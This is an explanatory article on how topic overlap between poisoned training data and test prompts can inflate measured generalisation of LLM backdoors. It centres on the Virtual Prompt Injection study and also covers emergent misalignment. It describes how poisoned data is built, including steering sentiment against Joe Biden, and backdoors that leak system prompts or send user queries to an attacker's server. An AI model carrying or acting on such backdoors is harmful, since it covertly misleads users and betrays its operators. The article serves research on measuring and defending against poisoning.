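# Topic leakage between poisoned training data and test prompts in measuring how LLM backdoors generalise

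## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to generalise

A backdoor in a large language model (LLM) is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means slipping a small number of doctored examples into the training data. Developers take much of that data from public datasets, outside contractors and their own users, so an attacker has several places to insert them. A poisoned model might, for instance, disparage one politician and treat every other subject fairly.

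A backdoor that worked only on the exact prompts in the poisoned training data would do little harm, because hardly anyone would type them. Researchers therefore test on prompts that the poisoned data did not contain, and say the backdoor generalises if the behaviour shows up there too. How much this result means depends on how new the test prompts are. A test prompt that does not appear word for word in the training data can still ask about the same thing as one that does, and the model can then answer by repeating what it learned.

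### A small example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open models, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples, to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In part of the training data, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaced the correct answer with the user's suggestion. When a user guesses Quito, the finished model still answers Lima, but if the same message opens with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that it is Quito.

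Here the phrase is the trigger, the doctored examples are the poisoned samples, and agreeing with the user is the planted behaviour. Khilar describes each model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test prompts that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for these models, and a backdoor that lowered it much would give itself away. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. For a model M and a set T of N triggered test prompts,

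$$\mathrm{ASR}(M,T)=\frac{\text{number of prompts in } T \text{ on which } M \text{ shows the planted behaviour}}{N}$$

A working backdoor of Khilar's kind scores close to 1.00. Because T is part of the definition, a model has a separate attack success rate for each set of prompts tested.

The raw rate also needs a baseline. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained text classifiers to give a wrong label whenever "James Bond" appears, and one model did so 89% of the time. But texts containing "Tom Jerry", a phrase absent from the poison, also got a wrong label about 20% of the time, because the models mislabel that many texts anyway. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, therefore subtract the model's success rate before poisoning from its rate afterwards and call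 the difference the gain. This removes successes that would have occurred without poisoning, but not those that occur because the model copies answers from the poison.

### Phrases and topics as triggers

A trigger can be specific tokens, such as the fixed string "Quartz ledger:", or it can be what the prompt is about. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind syntactic and the second semantic. For topic triggers, a useful term is "trigger scenario", which means the whole set of inputs on which the backdoor is supposed to act. The term comes from *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), where one example is "discussing Joe Biden".

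The line between the two is blurry. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers into levels, from single characters through words and sentences to grammar, meaning and style. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of one to five ordinary keywords from some field, which can appear anywhere in the query. In practice, such a list of words picks out a subject.

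The type of trigger affects how a backdoor can be tested. According to Wu and colleagues, an experimenter adds an explicit trigger to a prompt, but for a semantic trigger has to select prompts that already have the relevant feature. With a fixed phrase, any prompt can become a test prompt, and the same prompt without the phrase serves as its control. A semantic trigger can't be removed this way, because a question about a politician's health care plan becomes a different question without the politician. The tester has to write or collect new prompts on the topic, and all of them will resemble the poisoned data to some degree.

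### Three claims under one word

"The backdoor generalises" can mean that it works on new prompts about the same topic, on new topics when the same trigger is present, or with triggers absent from the training data. The claim being tested determines what the test data can share with the poisoned training data and what must be new.

| Claim | What the test may share with the poison | What has to be new |
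|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same topic | The topic, which is the trigger, and the kind of behaviour | Subtopics, wording, and the content of the answers |
| New subject matter, fixed trigger | The trigger phrase and the kind of behaviour | Subject matter and, for a strict test, question templates |
| New triggers | The kind of behaviour, and even the rest of the prompt | The trigger, including any distinctive word in it |

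**New prompts on the same topic.** *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. One of its backdoors makes a model hostile to Elon Musk whenever he comes up, with no inserted phrase. Across six models, the strongest version succeeded on 55% to 100% of test prompts with the trigger and 0% to 3% of prompts without it. The training and test sets are disjoint, so no test prompt is a copy of a poisoned training prompt.

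Test prompts that don't appear in the poisoned training data can still be similar to it, though. One example prompt in the collection asks what a "gigafactory" is, and the backdoored model replies with a complaint that the owner keeps missing deadlines. If the poisoned data already included complaints about Tesla's deadlines, the model may be repeating them. If it didn't, the model has generalised its negative tone to a subject the data didn't cover, but the success rate is the same in both cases.

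In classification tasks, the answers cannot be new. Wu and colleagues trained models to label any tweet about AI as negative, and the models gave that label to at least 99.67% of held-out tweets. Every poisoned sample and every successful test has the same one-word answer, so only the subtopics and wording of the tweets can differ.

A backdoor can generalise to new subject matter while its trigger stays fixed. A good example comes from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They added poisoned samples containing the trigger "James Bond" to five training datasets for sentiment and toxicity, then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen datasets the models had never seen, ranging from product reviews to poems. The two larger models they tested misread nearly all of these texts as positive. The subject matter was largely new,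 but the type of question stayed much the same, since both the poisoned and the held-out tasks involve some judgement between good and bad.

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) varies exactly that. Its poisoned data uses one template for film reviews, with "Positive" and "Negative" as the answers. Its held-out prompts put reviews in other sentences and ask for "good" or "bad", or a number of stars. The texts are still film reviews, so this tests new wording with the subject held roughly constant. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) makes a much smaller change, testing poisoned maths questions both with values seen in training and with 100 unseen ones. The unseen values make the prompts new but hardly change their subject.

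A backdoor can generalise to new triggers, which can be tested without changing the surrounding prompts. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that a high success rate with the training trigger may reflect memorisation of that one pattern. It defines a "trigger generalization gap" as the success rate with the original trigger minus the rate with unseen triggers, or zero if the difference is negative.

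The size of such a gap depends heavily on which unseen triggers the tester picks. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a classifier that screens for malicious prompts so that it passed any prompt opening with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) In the most heavily poisoned version, the training trigger worked every time. Citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time, but citations of other authorities, such as ISO and NIST, in the same format worked only 17% of the time. By Feng and colleagues' measure, the same model has a gap of 4 points with the first set of unseen triggers and 83 points with the second. Lelle concludes that the model had learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

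Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model on bad medical advice together with an instruction to answer inside a pair of "start" and "end" tags. On unrelated open-ended questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 10% to 11% with reworded versions, and under 0.2% without any instruction. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the instruction's meaning. That reading calls for caution because the reworded versions still name the same two tags, and Lelle's result suggests that a word kept from the original can produce most of the effect.

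### Topic leakage, and what else goes by that name

The problem in these cases is called "topic leakage" in research on authorship verification. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) uses the term for test topics that are supposed to be unseen but share information with the training topics, as when "restaurants" is in one set and "cooking" in the other. Applied to backdoors, topic leakage means that the training and test data have similar subject matter when a claim of generalisation assumes they do not.

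The last part of that definition matters most when the trigger is a topic. If the backdoor is meant to act on every prompt about a politician, a test prompt about that politician is not leakage. Leakage occurs when the two sets share a subtopic, such as when the poisoned data and the test questions both attack the politician's health care plan. Wording overlap means shared words, phrases or question templates, and it can occur without any shared subtopic, for example when every prompt in both sets begins "Compare the record of". Answers can also overlap, if the poisoned data contains a complaint that fits the test question.

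Genuine steering, by contrast, is the planted behaviour appearing on triggered prompts whose subtopics, wording and answers the poison did not supply. A model capable of this may also succeed on prompts close to the poison, but that success does not show whether the cause is steering or memorisation. Sometimes the planted behaviour itself partly settles which it is. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the behaviour is to print the system prompt, the operator's private instructions to the model. The poison drew on ten common system prompts, but the model also revealed new ones, which it cannot have memorised because they did not exist when it was trained.

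*MetaBackdoor* calls this attack "prompt leakage", and the word "leakage" has several other uses. In security work it most often means the disclosure of private data, as in the title *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. Other authors use it for off-target activation, where the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. Both senses occur in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* by Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026). Their backdoor leaks data by sending users' queries to an attacker's server, and one of the trigger phrases they tried "leaks" in the second sense, because the backdoor also fired on 28% to 29% of inputs without that phrase. Lelle uses "leakage region" for the amounts of poison at which a backdoor starts to work occasionally.

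The same activation can count as off-target or as generalisation to a new trigger, depending on the trigger scenario. Hughes and colleagues poisoned a model using various names for Joe Biden as triggers and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of cases. This is a misfire if the attacker wanted only Biden to trigger it, but an auditor asking what the model has learned would see broad generalisation to prominent American politicians. A study therefore has to specify the trigger scenario before counting activations.

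### Why the difference matters in practice

A backdoor's success rate on prompts close to the training data can be a poor guide to how much harm the poisoned model would do in use, because users will ask questions the attacker never thought of. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the attacker's server on about 98% of the prompts it was training on, but on only about 13% of prompts from two held-out question sets. They attribute the gap to the limited variety of the training prompts. The experiment shows that one model's success rate can vary widely with the test prompts, but it does not isolate topic leakage, because the held-out questions differed from the training prompts in more than subject and the backdoor needed no trigger.

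A backdoor with a low rate on unfamiliar prompts can still affect most users. If most people who ask about a politician ask about the same few controversies, and the poisoned data covers those controversies, a model that only repeats that data will still affect most of them. Estimating how many users a backdoor would affect therefore requires its rates on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and some idea of what users ask.

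Overlap can make a defence look more effective than it is. Lelle built a detector that checks whether any of a set of phrases changes a suspect model's behaviour. When the set included some RFC citations, the detector separated all 30 poisoned models from 4 clean ones, even without the exact trigger. With every RFC citation removed, it missed 4 or 5 of the 30, depending on the statistic. This is direct evidence about overlap between triggers, but overlap between topics could plausibly have a similar effect. A defence that erases a few memorised answers would do well on test prompts close in topic to the poisoned data, but might fail to remove genuine steering.

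Test prompts that differ too much from the training prompts can cause the opposite error. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* looks at inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training so that an unwanted trait becomes tied to it. Across seven set-ups, the paper finds that researchers can misread results on generalisation when they do not control how far the test prompts have shifted from the training prompts. A trait may fade simply because the context no longer looks like training. A tester who tries a backdoor defence only on distant prompts could therefore credit the defence with a drop in backdoor behaviour that would have happened without it.

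## How overlap enters a test set: the case of Virtual Prompt Injection

Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), which Yan and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2024, is an early and widely reused experiment on topic triggers. They used more careful controls than several later studies did, but they generated their test prompts in the same way as their poisoned ones. Studies that reused the data or followed a similar design may therefore have the same topic overlap between poisoned and test prompts.

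### Building the poisoned data

An attacker using VPI picks a trigger scenario $X_t$, such as discussing Joe Biden, and a hidden instruction $p$, called the virtual prompt. The backdoored model $M$ should then respond to an instruction $x$ like this:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p, & \text{if } x\in X_t\\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x\oplus p$ is the instruction $x$ with the virtual prompt $p$ added to the end. Suppose $p$ is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." If a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan", the backdoored model is meant to answer as a normal model would if the user had typed both sentences. The virtual prompt never appears in the backdoored model's input.

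Yan and colleagues made their poisoned samples with two OpenAI models. They used ChatGPT to write the instructions, 20 at a time. They gave it the topic and a few general examples, and asked for varied verbs and a mix of questions and commands. An older model, text-davinci-003, acted as the teacher and answered each instruction with the virtual prompt attached. The actual virtual prompt was milder than the one above, with an instruction to make the overall sentiment towards the topic "subtly more negative" where appropriate. The researchers then deleted the virtual prompt and kept the original instruction with the steered answer.

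Yan and colleagues used 520 of these pairs to replace a random 1% of the training data for Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 instructions and answers. They ran separate attacks for Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Only seven of the original Alpaca instructions mentioned Biden, so nearly everything the model learned about him in fine-tuning came from the poisoned pairs.

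### Test prompts from the same source

To test each backdoor, Yan and colleagues repeated the instruction-writing step and collected 200 new prompts on the topic, so the same model wrote both the training and test prompts from the same request. The request didn't list the subtopics ChatGPT had already covered, and an LLM given the same request dozens of times tends to return to the same popular subjects. Asking for varied verbs doesn't prevent this, since "analyze", "assess" and "evaluate" can all introduce the same question.

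A rough calculation gives a sense of how much overlap to expect. If ChatGPT picks at random among $K$ equally common subtopics, the chance that a test prompt's subtopic also occurs somewhere among $n$ poisoned samples is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}$$

With 520 poisoned samples and 100 equally likely subtopics, a test prompt has a 99.5% chance of sharing a subtopic with at least one poisoned sample. With 500 subtopics, the chance is still 65%. The true number of subtopics is unknown, and some are surely more common than others, but heavy overlap should be expected by default when one generator produces both the poisoned samples and the test prompts.

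### The ROUGE filter

To limit overlap, Yan and colleagues required the ROUGE similarity between any training prompt and any test prompt to be below 0.6. ROUGE is a family of scores for shared wording, which researchers first used to grade automatic summaries. They don't specify which version they used, but it was probably ROUGE-L, which Alpaca's data pipeline uses to remove near-duplicates.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the two texts have $a$ and $b$ words, the usual form of the score is

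$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{a+b}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. Two ten-word prompts that share five words in the same order score 0.5 and still pass the filter.

Suppose "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" is one of the poisoned prompts. Standard ROUGE software splits "Biden's" into "biden" and "s", so the prompt counts as seven words. The table compares this prompt with three invented test prompts.

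| Test prompt | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L | Filter | Same subtopic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the health care plan proposed by Joe Biden | health care plan | 0.38 | Passes | Yes |
| What would Biden's proposals mean for people without medical insurance? | biden s | 0.22 | Passes | Yes |
| Analyze Joe Biden's student loan plan | analyze joe biden s plan | 0.71 | Rejected | No |

The filter lets through two prompts about health care and rejects the one about student loans. The first health care prompt passes only because the filter takes word order into account. ROUGE-1, which ignores order, gives it 0.63, just high enough to be rejected. The second scores 0.22 on either version because it shares hardly any words with the poisoned prompt. A ROUGE threshold limits overlap in wording, so it reduces topic leakage only to the extent that people use the same words for the same subject.

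There is some direct evidence that rewording and similarity filters leave topics in place. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had three language models rewrite poisoned exam questions, then removed the rewrites too similar to the originals. Triggers made of rare tokens disappeared completely, but when the trigger was the topic of AI, at least 99.58% of the remaining questions still had it. The subtopics that matter for VPI are narrower, but they are also part of a question's meaning, so they would probably survive rewording too.

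The amount of topic leakage in the VPI data is therefore unknown. Yan and colleagues report the threshold but not how many test prompts share a subtopic with a poisoned sample. Their data is public, so other researchers could count them.

### Results on the three topics

Yan and colleagues compared the poisoned model with several others. The most useful is a clean-topic control, which they trained on the same 520 trigger prompts but with the teacher's ordinary answers. They also gave the teacher the virtual prompt openly and had it answer the test prompts, as an upper bound on what the poisoned model could have learned. Another model was poisoned with AutoPoison, a different group's method, which attaches the hidden instruction to random Alpaca prompts instead of prompts on the topic. ChatGPT scored the sentiment of every answer from −5 to +5, and answers scoring below zero counted as negative.

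The table gives the percentage of negative answers for each topic. The last row is for a separate attack that inserts a line of code.

| Attack | Plain Alpaca | Clean-topic control | AutoPoison | Poisoned model | Teacher with open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
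| Code injection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 95.7 |

The clean-topic control stays close to plain Alpaca on all three topics, so the negativity must come from the poisoned answers, not merely from training on more prompts about Biden or abortion. But the control doesn't show whether the poisoned model learned a general attitude from those answers or learned the complaints themselves, because the control's training data contains few complaints to repeat.

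The poisoned model's close match with the teacher could come from genuine steering or from adapting poisoned answers to similar prompts. On Biden, the model and the teacher differ by one answer out of 200. The teacher also wrote the poisoned answers, under the same instruction and for the same kind of prompt, so about 44% of those answers should be negative too. A model that answered each test prompt by adapting the answer to the most similar poisoned prompt would then also be negative about 44% of the time.

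Yan and colleagues point out that some test prompts leave no room for negativity, such as those asking whom Biden served under as vice president or what his key achievements are. These prompts limit the rate of negative responses, so the poisoned model should be compared with the teacher rather than with 100%. They also explain why the effect levelled off at 520 poisoned samples.

The results with fewer samples are more informative about repetition. With 26 poisoned samples, 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 samples about 40% were. By the formula above, 26 samples would cover 23% of test prompts if there were 100 equally common subtopics. A model that could only repeat what it had learned about each subtopic should then have reached about 10%. For repetition alone to explain these results, there would have to be about 25 or 30 subtopics. An LLM writing about one politician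 might cover that few, especially if it writes about some more often than others. Still, the model was trained on each of the 26 samples only three times, and the result makes it likely that at least some of the effect is steering.

AutoPoison's results support the same conclusion. Its poisoned prompts were random, so hardly any can have shared a subtopic with the test prompts, yet negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6.0% to 34.5%. Across the three topics, AutoPoison produced between a quarter and slightly over half of VPI's increase. Yan and colleagues attribute VPI's advantage to training on prompts that call for the behaviour, but topic overlap could also explain part of it. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because prompts on the topic both demonstrate the behaviour and introduce the subtopics.

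It can be hard to tell whether an individual answer shows steering or repetition. On their project page, Yan and colleagues give a poisoned model's response to a request for an overview of Biden's stance on gun violence prevention. The model lists his proposals, then adds that many critics think they don't go far enough and that he hasn't done enough about the issue. ChatGPT scored this −2, so it counts as a success. But the complaint would fit almost any policy, so the model may have carried it over from a poisoned answer on another subject, which is somewhere between steering and repetition.

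### Contrast topics and other safeguards

Yan and colleagues also checked whether each backdoor affected answers outside its trigger scenario. For each attack they chose nine contrast topics and had ChatGPT write 200 prompts on each. The model with the Biden backdoor gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from zero, and about Donald Trump 36.0% of the time, up from 35.5%. The largest increase across the 27 contrast topics was for DeepMind under the OpenAI attack, from 6.2% to 11.5%.

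This is good evidence against off-target activation, but it doesn't show whether the model is repeating its training data. A model that had memorised complaints about Biden would pass the same test, because it wouldn't apply them to Harris.

On 218 general instructions from an outside test set, the poisoned models' answers scored between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 10 for quality, about the same as plain Alpaca's 5.1. The researchers also ran positive versions of the three attacks, but these are less informative because 82.5% of plain Alpaca's answers about Biden were already positive, which left little room for an increase.

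### The code test

For code injection, the trigger scenario is writing Python code, and the planted behaviour is inserting a harmless line that prints "pwned!". ChatGPT again wrote the training prompts, but this time Yan and colleagues took the test prompts from a different source, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. The poisoned model inserted the line in 39.6% of its answers, compared with 95.7% for the teacher model, which was explicitly told to insert it.

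So the poisoned model reached at least 94% of the teacher's rate on all three sentiment topics, and only 41% of it on code. This is the pattern one would expect if tests with prompts from the same source overstate generalisation. But the two kinds of attack differ in much more than the source of the test prompts, and Yan and colleagues offer three other explanations for the gap:

- The training prompts describe a program for the model to write, while HumanEval gives the beginning of a function for it to complete. The two tasks also use different templates.
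- The line can go in many places in the code, which makes it hard for the model to find a stable pattern.
- The line has nothing to do with the request, so it may act as noise in training.

The first explanation concerns the distance between training and test prompts, though in task and wording more than in subject. The other two are about the behaviour, and would apply even if ChatGPT had written the test problems. Results for larger models give these two some support. VPI's effect on code was weaker in a 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, and Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring noise.

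The paper's appendix suggests another explanation. Normal examples on the attacked topic weaken the poison's effect, and Alpaca's original data contains 131 Python instructions with normal answers but only seven that mention Biden. In a run with half the usual amount of poison, removing the normal Python examples raised the success rate from 17.1% to 29.3%. Adding a similar number of normal Biden examples lowered the negative rate on Biden from 44.5% to 29.0%. The code attack's effect also kept growing beyond 520 poisoned samples, until there were about 1,040.

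In a third test, the model again matched its teacher on test prompts from the same source as its training prompts. As an example of a benign use, Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to reason step by step on maths problems without being asked. Both the training and the test problems came from GSM, a published collection of school maths questions. The model's answers averaged 69.0 words, close to the 67.9 of the teacher, which was explicitly told to reason step by step, while the clean-topic control averaged 11.8. But step-by-step reasoning may be easier to learn than printing "pwned!" in answers to programming problems, because only the reasoning helps solve the problem.

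These results make it plausible that the origin of the test prompts matters, but they don't show how much. The missing experiment would test the code backdoor on new prompts from ChatGPT, and the Biden backdoor on questions that people wrote without seeing the poisoned data.

### Later studies with the same data or a similar design

Das and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with five kinds of backdoor, using both topics and fixed tokens as triggers, and ran over 1,000 evaluations. For all three topics, they reused the released VPI training and test sets to make their results comparable with earlier work. That is a sensible reason, but it means that all the measurements of bias use the same few hundred test prompts. They mention no further check for similarity when describing the data, so any topic leakage in the original sets remains.

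Their main results are average negativity scores on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). Without a backdoor, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 on each topic. With the standard version of VPI it averaged 0.37, and with the two fixed-token methods it averaged 0.21 and 0.22. Since every method used the same prompts, topic leakage is a less obvious explanation for the ranking than for the size of the scores, but it could still affect the ranking if some methods lead to more memorisation than others. The scores also shouldn't be compared with the original percentages, because they measure average intensity rather than a share of answers. VPI's score of 0.45 on Biden in one setting is therefore not a replication of the original 44.5%.

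Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, used new data with a similar structure to test whether larger models are easier to poison. They had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them in the style of a Fox News personality. They held out 50 questions for testing. Their training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 came from the remaining questions and the rest were passages from books. They describe the questions as distinct but mention no similarity filter. Since one model wrote all 150 questions about one man, the 50 test questions very likely share some subjects with the other 100.

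Across 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models generally learned more of the bias, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.022). The Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend. Yan and colleagues had also seen bias increase with model size when they used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, with negative answers about Biden rising from 33.0% in a 7-billion-parameter model to 40.5% in one with 65 billion. Larger models may pick up a general attitude faster, or they may remember more of the poisoned answers. Neither result shows which explanation is right, and either ability would raise the measured bias on a test set with overlapping subtopics.

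Hughes and colleagues more recently built a related backdoor about Elon Musk. They used Claude to write prompts in eight categories, such as comparisons, recommendations and historical questions, which should add variety. But if the training and test prompts come from the same eight categories, as seems likely, a test prompt can match a poisoned one in both subject and type. Their control is also weaker than VPI's for studying this overlap. They trained it on neutral answers about other subjects, so no model was trained on the Musk prompts with ordinary answers.

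Some papers use the name Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) for an attack with a different kind of trigger. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) studies backdoors in models that route each input through specialised subnetworks. Its comparison method labelled "VPI" puts the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" in front of every instruction, so the trigger is a fixed phrase, whatever the instruction is about. The method's success rates are therefore not evidence of how well a topic backdoor generalises.

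## How overlap can raise the measured success rate

A backdoored model can succeed on a test prompt because it recalls the answer to almost the same question, repeats a claim it learned about the subtopic, or responds to the way the question is phrased. A tester can't distinguish any of these from genuine steering using a single success rate. But they should produce different patterns, so the tester can check which prompts succeed and what the answers contain.

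### Recalling the answer to a near-duplicate

Suppose a poisoned sample pairs "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" with an answer that calls the plan unaffordable. The test prompt "Assess the health care plan proposed by Joe Biden" means the same thing, so the model can give much the same answer, but a ROUGE filter like the one in VPI would not remove the prompt. If the model succeeds by recalling poisoned answers, the success rate should drop once the tester removes reworded poisoned prompts from the test set, and the answers to those prompts should make the same points as the poisoned answers.

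The evidence on recall comes from research on benchmarks rather than backdoors. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They tested the filters that AI developers use to keep test questions out of training data, and no single filter caught more than about 6.5% of these duplicates.

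To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. Recall should help only with the half that the model trained on. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on that half and by 9 points on the other, so recall may account for about 8 of the 17 points. Reworded copies raised accuracy by 2 points on the trained half and by 7 on the other, and recall can't explain the larger gain on questions the model hadn't trained on. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, exact and reworded copies both added about 20 points to both halves. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with the kind of question each benchmark uses.

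Fine-tuning on items that resembled the MuSR questions without duplicating them barely changed accuracy. This is some evidence that a shared topic alone doesn't raise scores. But the result may not carry over to backdoor tests, because one complaint about a politician can answer many questions, while a benchmark question has one right answer that related material rarely contains.

### Repeating a claim about a subtopic

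The test prompt "What would Biden's proposals mean for people without medical insurance?" doesn't reword any poisoned prompt, but if a poisoned answer claimed that Biden's plan would raise premiums, the model can reuse that claim in its answer. A judge would score that answer as negative and count it as a success.

If the model is doing this, its negative answers should cluster on the subtopics the poison covered, and their complaints should match those in the poisoned answers. On a subtopic the poison left out, such as space exploration, the rate of negative answers should fall to about that of the clean-topic control. A model generally hostile to Biden would have to produce a new complaint there.

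A similar problem has arisen in studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small model on several ordinary datasets and read the answers that the standard LLM judge had marked as misaligned. Many of these answers just carried over the style or content of the training data. For example, a model trained on fiction answered a beginner's question about scuba diving with a long, unhelpful comic monologue. When the researchers described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such carry-over, the measured misalignment fell.

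In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) sort the test questions into 15 subject areas and drop those in the same area as the training data, on the grounds that such questions measure the training task itself. For example, they don't count a request for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

Evidence also suggests that misalignment fades gradually with distance from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activations and its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged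 −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

Topic leakage would produce this pattern, but other factors could too. In three of Li and colleagues' four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for the fourth, insecure code. Li and colleagues also averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts.

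### Responding to the template or format

Suppose that many of the poisoned prompts begin "Compare the record of". The model may learn to respond negatively when a prompt both mentions Biden and has this form. The backdoor would then succeed on "Compare the record of Joe Biden on trade with that of his predecessors", even if trade is a new subtopic. A tester can check for this by rewording the prompts without changing their subject, for example by asking "Did Biden's trade policy work?" If the success rate drops, the template was part of the trigger.

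Fine-tuned models can depend heavily on templates. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo 2 models to complete facts, such as which country a place belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own sentence template. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 92% of the time with the usual template, but only 51% of the time with a template from another type of fact. When key words were replaced with their opposites, which changes the meaning, the model still gave the trained answer 90% of the time. An ordinary paraphrase lowered the rate to 75%.

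Overlap in task may matter more than overlap in subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one cell of the grid, tested it on all twelve, and repeated this for each cell. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. The researchers found the same in a synthetic dataset, where they could set the similarity of subjects and tasks directly.

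Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for instance by rewriting medical questions and answers as code. Across the models and datasets they tried, format changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

These results suggest that varying the subtopics in a backdoor test isn't enough if every prompt still asks for an analysis. They don't show that topic overlap is unimportant, because medicine and finance are whole fields, while the subtopics in VPI are narrow enough for a model to reuse a particular complaint.

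### Behaviour tied to incidental context

A model's behaviour can also come to depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the task. Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, which ties an unwanted behaviour to a training instruction that explicitly asks for it.

In *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke tested whether the instruction's content matters. They replaced it with irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and tested the models without those sentences. In five of their seven set-ups, at least some of the learned behaviours still weakened moderately or strongly. They call this conditionalization, meaning that a model shows a behaviour much more when the prompt contains some fixed pattern from training.

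The pattern can be as bland as a neutral system prompt. In three set-ups, emergent misalignment fell when the test used a different neutral prompt from training. Training on many rewordings of the inoculation instruction usually restored some of the lost behaviour, as one would expect if the models had depended on its exact words.

The effect did not clearly appear in the other two set-ups. One was inconclusive. In the other, which taught models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, the irrelevant sentences made both behaviours spread further. Most of the results also rest on a single training run per condition. Riché and Warncke think conditionalization may account for part of the effects measured in earlier work on inoculation prompting, but they don't think those earlier findings are wrong.

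Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some models that pass the standard tests for misalignment misbehave when the test prompts resemble their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, one of which comes from a user who is bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. For two other questions with a maritime or seafood theme, the rates were 1.4% and 4.3%.

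Format had a larger effect than theme. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The trained model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the system prompt required answers written as Python strings, as in the code data, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. The questions didn't change, so their subject matter can't explain the increases.

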